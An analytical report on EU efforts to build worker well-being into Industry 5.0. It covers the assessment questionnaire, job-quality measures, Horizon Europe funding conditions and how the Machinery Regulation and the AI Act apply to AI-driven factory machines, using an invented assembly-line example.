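*Testing and validation of the prototype Industry 5.0 Learning and Assessment Tool* (Braun and Angione, 2024) describes a questionnaire with 119 questions, of which 52 are about human-centricity, 39 about resilience and 28 about sustainability. The user can answer yes, partially or no, and yes is always the desired answer. A picture of a "regenerative tree" then shows where the organisation is advanced and where it needs to do more.

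The two experts tested the questionnaire, without the tree, in 160 interviews across 20 member states in late 2024. They recruited participants individually and through their own connections, read each question aloud over a video call and entered the answers. About 45% of participants answered as managers and 41% as employees or individuals, while the rest spoke for the whole organisation. Participants came from industries well beyond manufacturing, so the results can't be taken to describe factories in particular.

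Small businesses gave more "yes" answers on human-centricity than large ones. Braun and Angione attributed this to greater agility and flatter hierarchies. They may be right, but it is hard to tell from a sample like this. A small firm without written policies may also find it easier to answer yes because it has less to check the answer against.

In late 2024, some of the participants testing the list of 52 questions noticed that its human-centricity part had no area for health and safety or for mental health. This was surprising because the January 2021 brief had put the well-being of the industry worker at the centre of production. The two experts agreed with the participants and recommended including more on mental health, safety and well-being.

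The questionnaire covers autonomy, but people struggled with the question: "Do you somehow preserve the cognitive dimension of work and autonomy in ..." It combines two of the eight features from the Beyond 4.0 project, so a respondent could truthfully answer yes to one half and no to the other. The word "somehow" also makes it hard to answer no. Several interviewees asked what the question meant. Others wanted questions aimed at shop-floor workers, or thought that only a group of people from across the company could answer correctly.

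Braun and Angione also presented company examples, including German Bionic, which makes a powered exoskeleton that supports lifts of up to 36 kilograms. The device collects data, and the employer can get reports on ergonomics, device use and task performance. The experts described this as closely following the human-centric approach and complying with data protection rules. Their account includes no injury figures or opinions from people who wear the device, so it illustrates the technology's potential, which was the weaker of the roadmap's two tests.

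The tool has no pass mark, and a company that answers no to all 52 questions faces no consequences. That is fine for a learning exercise, and most participants found it useful for reflection. But the designers also want it to give investors and policymakers an overview of a company's performance. If money depended on the result, companies would have an incentive to answer yes to vague questions about themselves.

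The European Commission wrote in the notice accompanying the test results for its *Prototype I5.0 learning and assessment tool* that the findings could feed into discussions of a future monitoring framework. The tool was still a prototype in March 2026. The Commission has also published a separate study of existing indicators, which its researchers tested on the car industry and energy-intensive industries. PROSPECTS 5.0, a project listed in CORDIS, the Commission's database of EU-funded research, developed another assessment framework with 14 industrial cases. There is no agreement on which framework to use.

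### Seven dimensions of job quality

Research on job quality is older than Industry 5.0 and has more developed measures. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, defines job quality by the features of work and employment that affect workers' health and well-being. It measures seven dimensions, each with its own index: physical environment, social environment, working time quality, work intensity, skills and discretion, prospects, and earnings. The data come from its European Working Conditions Survey, in which workers describe their own jobs.

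Some of the roadmap's goals match these dimensions fairly well. Work-life balance fits under working time, and empowerment and lifelong learning fit under skills and discretion. But the goals do not include earnings or work intensity, the two dimensions where improvements for workers are most likely to cost the company money.

Job quality is hard to measure because it depends on context and changes over time, according to *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape's July 2026 paper for the European Parliament's research service. Earlier approaches concentrated on wages, contracts, social protection, working time and safety. Later ones added autonomy, work intensity, the use of skills and psychosocial risks (risks to mental health from the way work is organised). Existing concepts also differ in what they include. The Employment Committee, which advises EU employment ministers, updated its framework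 in June 2025. The framework now has 13 dimensions, including collective bargaining coverage and social protection.

Those two are useful for comparing Sweden and Romania, but they are of little help in judging an assembly station, because a new scheduling program leaves both unchanged. Eurofound's dimensions fit a workstation better, but a national average for work intensity can't show what one program did in one plant. That requires asking the people who work there, preferably before and after the change.

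The answers may also differ between workers doing the same job. Hirsch-Kreinsen found that low-skilled employees often preferred predictable routines, which is a reason not to treat every loss of variety as a loss of well-being. The finding gives less support to speeding up the line, since a predictable routine can still be too fast.

BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, doubts that the EU should monitor job quality at all. According to Pape, it considers job quality in Europe generally good and much higher than in other regions, and it warns that criteria that strictly categorise jobs would create a hierarchy. This objection has some merit against a single score for every job in Europe. But any threshold, including the noise limit, sorts jobs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and few people would abolish the noise limit for that reason. It is also hard to know whether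 European jobs are generally good without measuring their quality.

A more practical difficulty is the shortage of data about what happens inside companies. Oeij, Lenaerts and colleagues (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Workforce Skills for Industry 5.0*, noted that the concept of Industry 5.0 applies to a whole industry or even society, and lacks the detail companies and employees would need to recognise it in a workplace. No single source can provide the missing data, and most EU-wide sources have limited information about how organisations and work change. National surveys and registers are easier to link at company level. Job adverts collected from the web are more up to date, but they are not automatically representative, and they seldom mention that software will set the pace of work. The researchers warned that policy discussions had gone further than the data supported, so firm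 conclusions would be premature.

### One pace function, several verdicts

The pace function at the invented assembly station shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that after a year it has raised the line's output from 55 to 60 motors an hour. The worker now has 60 seconds per motor instead of about 65, and fits parts to 40 more motors in an eight-hour shift. The software also evens out the flow of parts, so fewer people rush to clear a backlog and injuries fall. But workers used to gain a short pause by working ahead, and now the software responds to faster completion times by speeding up the line.

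The figures below are invented too. The last column converts each change into points on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Indicator | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded injuries per year | 6 | 4 | +10 |
| Motors per hour | 55 | 60 | +15 |
| Workers who can keep up without rushing | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Workers who can vary their own speed | 50% | 40% | −10 |

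The average of the four changes is +1.25 points, so the pace function has made the station slightly more human-centric. If the second row is left out because the company's output is not the worker's well-being, the average of the remaining three is −3.3, and the same software has made the station worse. Including output is consistent with the roadmap, which lists productivity among its human-centric goals and whose survey listed efficiency among the human-centric aspects of a purchase.

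The result depends on the threshold as much as on the average. The pace function fails if no indicator may get worse, whether or not output is counted, but passes if a drop of up to ten points is allowed. Someone has to decide how much extra rushing is acceptable in exchange for two fewer injuries, because no formula can settle that.

The company already records injuries and output, but it can get the other two figures only by asking workers, who will answer more honestly if their supervisor can't see who said what. A manager who relies on existing records will find two improvements and no drawbacks. Even the injury figure is uncertain, because a fall from six to four could be chance, and strain from repeated movements can take years to become a recorded injury.

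Eurofound's approach would give separate results for each aspect of the job instead of a single verdict. The station would probably do better on physical environment and worse on work intensity and on skills and discretion. Separate results are less convenient for a company that wants a certificate, but they show losses that an average would hide.

The Community of Practice tool might miss most of this. Its testers found that it has no area for health and safety, so the fall in injuries could go unnoticed. On autonomy, a manager could answer "partially" because workers still choose the order in which they fit some of the parts.

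## How the aim is written into research and industrial funding

The Industry 5.0 assessment tools are voluntary and have no thresholds. Public funding could be stricter, since a company must accept the funder's conditions to get a grant. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, can turn a worker well-being aim into a contractual duty. But applicants largely write that duty themselves, and most of it ends with the project.

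### How an aim becomes a duty

The Commission publishes a work programme, which lists what it will fund over the next year or two. Each entry, called a topic, has a budget, a short list of "expected outcomes" and a longer text on what the research should cover. Universities, companies and other organisations then form consortia and send in proposals.

Independent experts score the proposals on three criteria. Excellence covers the objectives and the method, impact covers how the results would lead to the expected outcomes, and implementation covers the work plan and the partners. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Horizon Europe Masterclass* (2026), each criterion is worth up to 5 points, and a proposal needs at least 3 on each and 10 overall.

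A proposal can earn points for worker well-being only through these three criteria, because well-being is not a criterion itself. Suppose a consortium wants to develop the pace function for the motor plant, under a topic that lists well-being among its outcomes. If the applicants write only that workers will benefit from a smoother flow of parts, the experts can mark them down on impact. If they plan to measure rushing and fatigue before and after the trial, they can gain points for their method. On the evaluation form of Europe's Rail (2026), the EU's rail research partnership, a 4 allows for a small number of shortcomings and a 5 only for minor ones. A proposal with a weak passage on workers might therefore lose half a point or a point, though it would probably lose nothing under a topic that doesn't mention workers.

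A one-point difference in evaluation scores can determine which proposals are funded. Ideal-ist's *Drivers and success factors for progress towards Industry 5.0 (RIA)* gives the results of a 2023 call that included this topic. Of the 74 proposals submitted, 42 cleared the thresholds. Together, those 42 requested €114 million, but the call had only €55 million.

When proposals have equal scores, the Commission gives priority first to one that covers aspects of the call that higher-ranked proposals leave out, and then to the one with the better excellence score (Vergara, 2026, *Evaluation Processes*). A proposal centred on workers could benefit from the first rule if the higher-ranked proposals deal only with technology.

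The Commission has since made the impact criterion less demanding. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* reports that in the main 2026–2027 calls, experts no longer judge the "likely scale and significance" of a project's contributions. This saves applicants some speculative writing, but it also gives a proposal that would greatly help thousands of workers less of an advantage over one that would slightly help a few.

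The aim becomes binding when the winning applicants sign the grant agreement. Their project description becomes an annex to the agreement, and they must carry out the work it describes. If they promised to interview 60 assemblers before and after the trial, they must do so. They are not similarly obliged to make the assemblers feel better, even if they predicted that result, because research can fail.

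The partners report at intervals to the Commission or one of its agencies, which can withhold money or end the grant if the partners do not do the work. The assemblers are not parties to the contract, so they can complain if the consortium drops the interviews, but they generally cannot enforce it.

Some duties in the standard agreement apply whatever the topic. For example, researchers need informed consent from the workers they study, which matters when the workers' employer is a project partner. But the clause on working conditions protects the researchers. The European Commission (2026) last changed the ethics section in June 2026, for calls that allow research with both civilian and military uses.

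### Two Industry 5.0 topics, two years apart

The 2023 topic on drivers of Industry 5.0 offered €4 million for one project and attracted six proposals. The Commission opened the topic by describing an industry "placing the wellbeing of the worker at the centre". But the expected outcomes are wider uptake of Industry 5.0 practices and sound data on that uptake, with no mention of well-being. A consortium could therefore do well on impact by showing how more companies would adopt Industry 5.0, without showing that their workers would be better off.

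The rest of the text is more demanding. The winners had to study at least ten cases in different countries, including less successful ones, and could not rely on desk research alone. They also had to examine trade-offs, effects on inequality and tools for measuring progress. The Commission wanted to know how workers "accept and relate to" advanced technology, which is a narrower question than whether the technology is good for them. The text lists trade unions and employers' organisations as recipients of the findings but does not require their involvement in producing them.

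The 2025 topic on system innovation offered €3 million, again for one project, and does not mention well-being. The European Commission wanted proven incentives for companies to change, better skills, more competitive industries and help in attracting "best talent". The text treats workers mainly as a source of skills that companies lack, which may help electricians but does little for an assembler whom the plant can replace within a week.

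The Commission also asked for regional trials with "quadruple or quintuple helix stakeholders". The first four groups are business, government, universities and civil society, and the fifth is the environment. A union would fit under civil society, but applicants did not have to invite one.

This topic took up about half a percent of a €539 million call, so it would be unfair to judge the whole 2025 programme by it. Ideal-ist's *Towards human-centric, sustainable and resilient energy-intensive industries* covers another topic in the same call, whose first expected outcome includes "radical workplace innovation". In a third topic, as Ideal-ist reproduces it, the Commission wrote that trade unions "may also be considered". The verb matters because experts can deduct points when applicants ignore a "should", but can hardly do so when they ignore a "may".

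### Workers in the 2026–2027 programme

The Commission adopted the current Horizon Europe work programme on 11 December 2025. The EU and associated countries will invest more than €14 billion under it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission’s 2026-2027 work programme simplifies participation and funding procedures*. No topic in the part on digital technology, industry and space has "Industry 5.0" in its title. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) still has a chapter on technologies "driving human-centric innovation", but four of its five topics are on virtual worlds and the other is on digital standardisation.

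Workers now appear in topics on industrial AI, which have much larger budgets.

| Topic | Budget | Projects expected | Where workers' interests appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers of Industry 5.0 (2023) | €4 million | 1 | Scope text only |
| System innovation for Industry 5.0 (2025) | €3 million | 1 | As skills and talent |
| AI for the process industries (2026) | €30 million | 6 | One of three expected outcomes |
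| Human/AI collaboration (2027) | €30 million | 5 | One of two expected outcomes |

One expected outcome for the process industries, such as steel and chemicals, is to improve working conditions "by using AI technologies, metaverse, and robots". Applicants choose one of three areas of work, only one of which covers health risks and more attractive workplaces. A consortium that chooses faster development of new materials would have little to offer on working conditions and might lose a few points for it.

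The 2027 topic matches the well-being aim most closely. Ideal-ist's *New approaches for Human/AI collaboration for the workforce of the future* lists well-being, inclusion, up-skilling and career evolution in its first expected outcome. But the Commission also wrote that AI can capture knowledge scattered among employees, so that companies "really own the knowledge" and can train newcomers faster. Experienced workers are hard to replace largely because of their know-how. Once the company has that know-how in software, their jobs may become easier, but they may also have a weaker position in pay talks. Applicants must work on at least two of three areas, so they can avoid knowledge capture only by choosing both of the others.

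In the first of two selection stages, experts judge only excellence and impact, and applicants may not reveal who their partners are. The experts can credit a good method for involving workers, but they cannot see whether the consortium includes a trade union or an ergonomics institute, which would be a sign of serious intent. Part of the first-stage selection is also random. Applications close on 2 February 2027, so any effect on factories is years away.

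### What the funded projects built and measured

SEISMEC is the largest of the projects specifically about human-centric industry. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Better work, better workplaces* reports that it won €10 million under a 2023 funding topic for pilots. It started in January 2024 and runs for roughly four years, according to *SEISMEC*, a page by the trade union confederation CESI.

SEISMEC has 17 pilots in 14 countries, according to CORDIS's *Supporting European Industry Success Maximization through Empowerment Centred development*. Researchers assess them on eight "empowerment factors": creativity, collaboration, autonomy, automation, productivity, privacy, safety and job satisfaction. Automation and productivity are odd measures of a worker's power. Oeij (2026) used a better list when he presented SEISMEC and its sister project BRIDGES 5.0 in *The changing tide of EU policy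 from Industry4.0 to Industry5.0*. His seven dimensions of job quality include pay and "voice and representation", which are not among the eight factors.

The tools are more promising. SEISMEC's researchers are developing scheduling software that can explain its decisions, and sensors that let workers give feedback. Workers start and control the data collection, which they cannot do with the fatigue camera at the assembly station, and the device processes the data on the spot. By June 2025, all the pilots had started designing their changes, so there were no effects on workers to report yet.

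BRIDGES 5.0, which began in January 2023, is about skills. CORDIS's *Bridging Risks to an Inclusive Digital and Green future* covers its first 18 months. In that time, researchers showed that they could infer a company's values from its job adverts, though adverts may describe those values more favourably than staff would. Under impact, the partners mentioned three published articles and more than 1,000 people reached at events. These results are normal for a young research project, but they measure attention. The project has since run training trials with companies and networks, including Mondragon, the Basque group of cooperatives.

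PROSPECTS 5.0, which has 30 partners, took up the 2023 topic on drivers. CORDIS's *PROGRESS TOWARDS INDUSTRY 5-0* reports that all 14 of the project's cases had collected data on "selected" indicators by June 2025, with the analysis still to come. Companies can adapt the set of indicators to their situation, while a standard core keeps the results comparable. This flexibility is sensible for such different workplaces, but a company may be tempted to leave out indicators that could reveal problems.

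AI REDGIO 5.0 has finished, so it is a better test of what remains after a grant ends. It received just under €7.5 million from the EU to bring AI into small manufacturing firms, mainly AI that runs on or near the machine. CORDIS lists 41 experiments, of which 14 took place in teaching factories, "with particular attention to human-centric innovation". Another seven, in small firms, focused on productivity and agility, and the remaining 20 focused on sustainability and recycling. Firms could get up to €60,000 each for these 20, according to EFFRA's *AI REDGIO 5.0*. The experiments that focused most on workers were therefore in training facilities, which have no delivery deadlines to meet.

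The final summary reports that the small firms demonstrated the benefits of AI, but it gives no measured effects on workers and no count of the firms that kept using the systems. A network of regional advice centres continued after the grant ended and now offers more than 500 services. According to Politecnico di Milano's *AI REDGIO 5.0 project ends*, the coordinators also handed over a training programme and an updated questionnaire on how advanced a company is.

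CORDIS's *Human-centric manufacturing*, a Commission showcase, presents ten older projects. In four of them, the humans at the centre are customers, who help to design detergent, furniture and other products. Four others, including SHERLOCK and SHAREWORK, developed more perceptive and reliable robots that can work more safely beside people. The remaining two built machines for delicate assembly tasks. The overview says that such work is already creating safer and more skilled jobs, but it gives no figures on accidents, skills or the number of workers affected.

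A newer project, SHIFT 5.0, closely fits the 2025 topic on system innovation. According to CORDIS, it includes trials in six regions and nearly €1 million for up to 12 pilots led by small firms. If there are 12, each would get a little over €80,000, which may pay for a good experiment but is too little to re-equip a production line.

### Where a grant stops

Grant conditions apply only to those who accept the grant. Dhondt (2025), the coordinator of BRIDGES 5.0, wrote that human-centricity "presupposes that companies are willing to take care of their workers", and that this assumption deserves scrutiny. Research programmes mostly deal with willing companies, which also weakens the evidence, because a method that works in a plant whose managers volunteered may fail where managers resent it.

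Nearly all the duties end with the project. If the motor plant tests its pace function in a three-year project, it may have to survey its workers and discuss the results with them. In the fourth year it can raise the line speed without breaching the agreement. Another plant that buys the same software has no such duties.

The Commission can make grantees' duties last beyond the end of a project. For its topic on AI in the process industries, it reserved the right to object if grantees transfer ownership of their results, or license them exclusively, up to four years after the project ends. This clause protects European control of technology, but the topic has no similar clause on how the technology affects workers.

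Horizon Europe also funds research more than everyday use. The EU rates technologies on a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system works in normal operation). Projects under the 2027 topic should reach level 6, a demonstration in realistic conditions. A €50 million call for start-ups in 2024 was closer to the market. According to CORDIS, the start-ups' AI and virtual reality tools "should" follow human-centricity principles, partly because this would give European companies a competitive advantage.

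The Commission has a separate scheme for skills, the Pact for Skills, launched in November 2020. Companies, unions, training providers and public authorities sign a charter and make their own commitments, such as training a certain number of people. The partnership for the car industry set out to train 5% of the workforce each year, or around 700,000 people in total. This target can be checked, but members face no penalty for missing their targets, and workers cannot use the charter to demand a course. Workers can also complete the training and return to jobs where software makes all the interesting decisions.

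### What larger funds require

Research grants are small compared with the EU's farm, recovery and industrial funds, so attaching conditions about the treatment of workers to those larger funds could reach many more employers.

Since 2025, every EU member state has had to link direct farm payments to certain rules on working conditions, health and safety, and work equipment. Farmers found to have broken these rules can lose part of their subsidy. The scheme adds no new labour standards, but it makes breaking the old ones more expensive, and it relies on existing national inspection systems. Manufacturers have no equivalent general scheme. Under the EU's Financial Regulation of 2024, programmes should respect working conditions under existing laws and collective agreements, where feasible and appropriate. This wording leaves programmes a lot of discretion and sets no standards beyond existing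 ones.

The Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund of about €650 billion, paid governments for meeting agreed milestones by 31 August 2026. Some of these milestones were labour reforms. Spain's plan included its 2021 law on delivery riders, which also gave works councils in all sectors a right to information about algorithms that affect working conditions. Unlike a research grant, this law reaches ordinary factories. But Spain's government had already negotiated it with unions and employers, so the EU money may not have made much difference.

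Italy generally required contractors on projects paid for by the Facility to reserve at least 30% of the necessary new jobs for young people and women. An inspector can easily check compliance, but the rule doesn't cover what the jobs are like.

State aid rules limit what national governments may give to companies. Under exemption rules dating from 2014, a government can pay up to half the cost of a company's training without asking the Commission first, and up to 70% for a small firm. It cannot use this exemption for training that the law already requires. A large company that receives regional investment aid generally has to keep the investment in the region for five years. Governments may add conditions on job quality, but the rules do not require them to. The motor plant could therefore receive aid for a new line with no condition on line speed, as long as it kept the line in place for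 five years.

### The dispute over social conditionality

In *Europe's Industrial Tsunami Demands a Quality Jobs Act*, Kirton-Darling (2026) called for public funding conditions that require companies to respect collective bargaining and train their workers. She leads industriAll Europe, a union federation with members in steel, chemicals and other energy-intensive industries. These industries employ 2.6 million people in the EU, and she reports that the Commission has warned that about half of those jobs could disappear.

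She also argues that companies with vacancies often lack good jobs rather than skilled people. If she is right, paying for more courses won't fill the vacancies, but funding conditions on pay and safety might. However, skill shortages and bad jobs can coexist, and her article does not try to separate their effects. Her proposal to tie money to training is easier to put into practice than a general demand for quality jobs, because an auditor can check whether a company provided the training.

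Employers' organisations generally object that such conditions add paperwork and put off smaller firms. This is a fair point for a firm applying for €60,000, which might spend much of the money on showing that it meets the conditions, but it is less convincing for a company that wants tens of millions for a new plant. Dhondt puts the cost of complying with the EU's directive on companies' supply-chain duties at under 0.1% of turnover. Those duties are different, but the figure suggests that large companies can afford some checks.

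Employers also argue that industrial funds should go to the investments that do most for competitiveness, and that companies may invest elsewhere if the EU sets too many conditions. The strength of this argument depends on the condition. Few investors would leave over a duty to survey workers about a new system, but a duty to keep every job for ten years might well drive some away.

A funding rule that requires a collective agreement would exclude many firms, especially small ones and those in central and eastern Europe, even if they treat their workers well. Some of these firms have no agreement because none of their workers belong to a union. A milder rule could require firms to negotiate if their workers ask, but employers may still see this as interference in bargaining that should be voluntary.

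Funding conditions also carry a legal risk. In the *Rüffert* case of 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German state of Lower Saxony could not make a building contractor's Polish subcontractor pay local collectively agreed wages, because the agreement was not binding on the whole industry. In 2015, in *RegioPost*, the Court accepted a minimum wage for public contracts that a state had set by law. Both cases were about public contracts rather than grants, so they do not settle what a funding programme may require, but they suggest that a condition is safer when it rests on a law that treats all companies alike.

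The next chance to add such conditions is the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund worth €409 billion, including €175 billion for the next research programme. Unions criticised the proposal because companies could receive money without meeting general conditions on collective bargaining or job quality. The Commission also proposed that 14% of the money for separate national and regional plans should go to social aims. This would set how much governments spend on those aims but would not regulate how subsidised companies treat their staff.

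Governments were still working on the research funding rules in 2026. The Council of the EU's draft (2026) refers to a main regulation for the objectives and a specific programme for the detailed rules. Legislators could write a job quality condition into either. If they leave it out of both, the Commission could still add one to individual funding topics, where it would bind only the winning applicants.

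## What machine safety law requires of AI in factory equipment

Every manufacturer that wants to sell a robot arm or a conveyor in Europe must follow machine safety law, whereas a company can avoid the conditions of an EU grant by not applying for one. One of the law's rules covers tiredness and stress as well as injuries.

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace a directive from 2006. Unlike the directive, it has rules written for machines that learn.

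### How a machine gets its CE marking

EU legislators set mandatory goals for machine safety, called essential health and safety requirements, and left manufacturers to work out the technical details of meeting them. Annex III of the Regulation lists these requirements, which range from lighting and noise to the reliability of control software.

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment that sets out the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must then deal with the risks in a fixed order. It designs the hazard out if possible, adds guards or protective devices if not, and may rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. For a machine that learns, the assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the way the manufacturer intends the machine to evolve.

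The technical detail comes mostly from harmonised standards. For example, Annex III requires protective devices to keep people from reaching moving parts while the parts are moving. A long-standing standard on where to put such devices, EN ISO 13855, turns this into arithmetic. The minimum distance between the detection zone and the danger is:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed of the approaching hand, T is the total time it takes to detect the hand and stop the machine, and C is a margin for how far someone can reach before the sensor reacts. For short distances, the standard sets K at 2 metres per second. Suppose the stop function and the robot arm at the invented assembly station together take 0.2 seconds. The hand travels 40 centimetres in that time, so the detection zone must begin at least 40 centimetres plus the margin from the arm. If a slower AI model adds 0.05 seconds, the zone must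 begin another 10 centimetres away.

The manufacturer must then show that the machine complies. For most machines, the manufacturer carries out this conformity assessment itself. For 19 riskier categories, such as certain saws and presses, it may do so only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, or common specifications. The Commission can write common specifications when standards are missing. For six more categories, including two that concern machine learning, the manufacturer must always use a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation.

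The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the machine. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the machine meets EU law, so it doesn't mean an authority has inspected it. National market surveillance authorities usually step in later, when they have reason to believe a machine is dangerous. They can demand the technical file, which the manufacturer must keep for ten years, and if necessary the source code. They can order the manufacturer to fix the machine, and ban or recall the machine if the manufacturer doesn't. They can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but still puts people at risk. Each country sets its own penalties.

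An employer normally has no duties under this law because it only uses the machine, but it does have duties if it builds a machine for its own plant or substantially modifies one. The new requirements don't apply to machines that were on the market before 20 January 2027, so a robot arm that the motor plant bought in 2026 can stay as it is.

### A binding rule on fatigue and stress

Under section 1.1.6 of Annex III, manufacturers must eliminate "the discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress faced by the operator", or reduce them to the minimum possible. The European Union lists seven principles they must take into account. Most are about the operator's body or the interface with the machine, such as leaving enough space to move. One principle, "avoiding a machine-determined work rate", is about the pace of work.

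This rule goes further than anything in the Industry 5.0 papers because it is binding. The manufacturer has to reduce fatigue and stress, and an authority can check whether it has done so and take the machine off the market if it hasn't. The 2006 directive had a similar rule that already included the principle about the work rate. But machine-paced lines are still common in European factories, which suggests that authorities have not enforced the principle strictly.

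The wording partly explains this. Manufacturers only have to take the principles into account, so a line that sets the pace is not illegal in itself. The rule sets no limit such as a maximum number of movements per minute, and engineers cannot calculate "the minimum possible" as they can the safe distance from a robot arm. A manufacturer that cannot fully meet a requirement with the state of the art only has to come as close as possible. The rule also applies only "under the intended conditions of use". The manufacturer decides a line's range of speeds, but the employer decides how many people work on it and how long they work between breaks.

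The rule protects only the "operator", which the Regulation defines as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A worker who loads parts into a press clearly operates it. It is less clear whether someone who fits parts by hand beside a robot arm does, though a court could well decide that this person operates the line as a whole. Another of the seven principles, "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", protects workers who have to monitor a machine. There is no matching principle on the surveillance of workers by machines.

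Standards could make the rule firmer. In *Signed, sealed, delivered*, a publication by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) welcomed the Commission's request for new machinery standards because the request covers psychological stress and cognitive workload. A standard might, for example, specify how much stock to keep between two stations so that a worker can briefly work ahead or fall behind.

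Whether the rule covers the pace function depends on who sells it. If the company that builds the line includes the function, the software is part of the machine, and the company has to consider its effect on fatigue. The company would struggle to defend software that speeds up the line whenever workers get ahead, because that takes away what little control they had over their rhythm.

But the motor plant bought its pace function from a separate software supplier. Software sold on its own generally falls under the Regulation only if it ensures a safety function, so this supplier has no duty under the ergonomics rule. Connecting the software to the line usually won't make the plant a manufacturer either, because that requires a "substantial" modification. A modification is substantial only if it makes the machine more dangerous in a way that calls for new guards or protective devices, or for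 measures to keep it stable or strong. Such measures don't prevent exhaustion, so a risk of exhaustion usually won't meet this test. The original line builder still has to consider reasonably foreseeable uses of the line, but it can answer that it didn't choose the software. The same program can therefore be subject to a binding well-being rule in one plant but not in another.

### Robots within arm's reach

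The traditional way to make an industrial robot safe is to put a fence around it. The Regulation also covers people and machines that share a space. Manufacturers must adapt their precautions to whether a person works near the machine or interacts with it. The sentence that sets this requirement also covers "the psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction". A robot arm that always stops before touching the worker but swings towards their face once a minute could therefore break the rule.

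Another ergonomic principle is that machines that can evolve and act with some autonomy should, where relevant, communicate what they are going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. A simple example would be a light that shows where a robot arm will move next. This comes fairly close to the explanations that the Commission officials wanted for workers in 2021, but it covers only the machine's own actions, so a worker could not use it to find out why the scoring function keeps assigning them the worst tasks.

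If part of a protective device fails, the machine must stop or stay off, so a robot arm has to stop if the camera in its stop function breaks. A trained model creates a harder problem because it can overlook a hand in a dark glove even when every component works. A general rule covers such cases by requiring that errors in the logic of a control system not lead to hazardous situations. That is the right goal, but a manufacturer can't prove that a model will never overlook a hand, so it has to decide how much testing is enough.

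### Safety functions that learn

The Regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its safety software must be able to record data about its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A notified body must assess any safety function that depends on self-evolving machine learning. If the function is built into a machine, the body assesses only the system that performs it, not the rest of the machine.

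These rules are fairly strict, but the legislators did not define "self-evolving". The supplier of the stop function might train its model once and freeze it before delivery. The frozen model would still be an AI system under the AI Act, whose definition does not require learning after delivery. Under the Machinery Regulation, however, the supplier could argue that the model no longer evolves. If that argument held, the stop function would fall into an older category, protective devices that detect people, and the supplier could assess it without a notified body if harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements.

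An authority could reply that "partially" is a broad word and that the behaviour still came from machine learning. That reading makes sense for safety, since a model doesn't become easier to inspect when it stops learning, but the supplier's reading fits the wording at least as well.

### From Section A to Section B

The AI Act was going to add a second set of rules. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and requires third-party assessment. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI systems covered by the laws in Section A of that annex, such as those on toys and lifts. For Section B laws, such as those on cars and aircraft, the EU writes corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

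With the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The table compares some of what the Regulation already contains with what the Commission must carry over.

| Subject | Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | AI Act requirement to carry over |
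|---|---|---|
| Training data | No specific rule | Suitable data, with checks for bias |
| Records | Data on safety decisions, for one year (self-evolving systems) | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| Human control | Correction possible at all times (self-evolving systems) | Design that lets people oversee and stop the system |
| After the sale | Correct or recall unsafe machines and inform authorities | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |

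Before 20 January 2027, workers beside an AI-controlled robot have only the protection of the more general rules in the 2006 directive. From then until the delegated acts apply, they have the protection in the middle column. Employers must also carry out their own risk assessments under health and safety law.

This gap comes from the Omnibus's postponement, not from the transfer of machinery out of Section A. The AI Act's requirements for AI in products were originally due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028, including for Section A products. Workers would therefore have lost a year of protection even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The transfer adds a different risk. If the Commission misses its deadline, the requirements will start to apply to lifts and toys but not to machines.

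The Omnibus also lets manufacturers rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, presents this as a solution for the time before the delegated act. It will probably matter more afterwards, because the standards create a presumption that a system meets Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI, and Annex III does not yet contain any.

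The interim arrangement may have to last a long time. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even at the faster rate, a committee that starts work when the new requirements apply in 2028 would not finish its standard until 2032.

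### What counts as a safety component

The delegated acts will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so much depends on the definition of a safety component. The Omnibus has a new one, under which a component can qualify in either of two ways:

- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
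- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

In the article itself, only the part about intended purpose is new. Most of the narrowing is in recital 7, part of the law's introductory explanations. There the legislators wrote that a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Being inside a machine doesn't by itself give a system a safety function either.

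A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so a component can still qualify in the second way. The European Parliament's summary *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* supports this reading. According to the summary, AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance avoid automatic high-risk duties if their failure poses no health or safety risk.

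The stop function is clearly a safety component, because its only purpose is to prevent injuries. The pace function is meant to increase the number of motors the line produces, so it has no safety function. Its supplier can say so in the documentation, and the classification depends on the provider's stated purpose.

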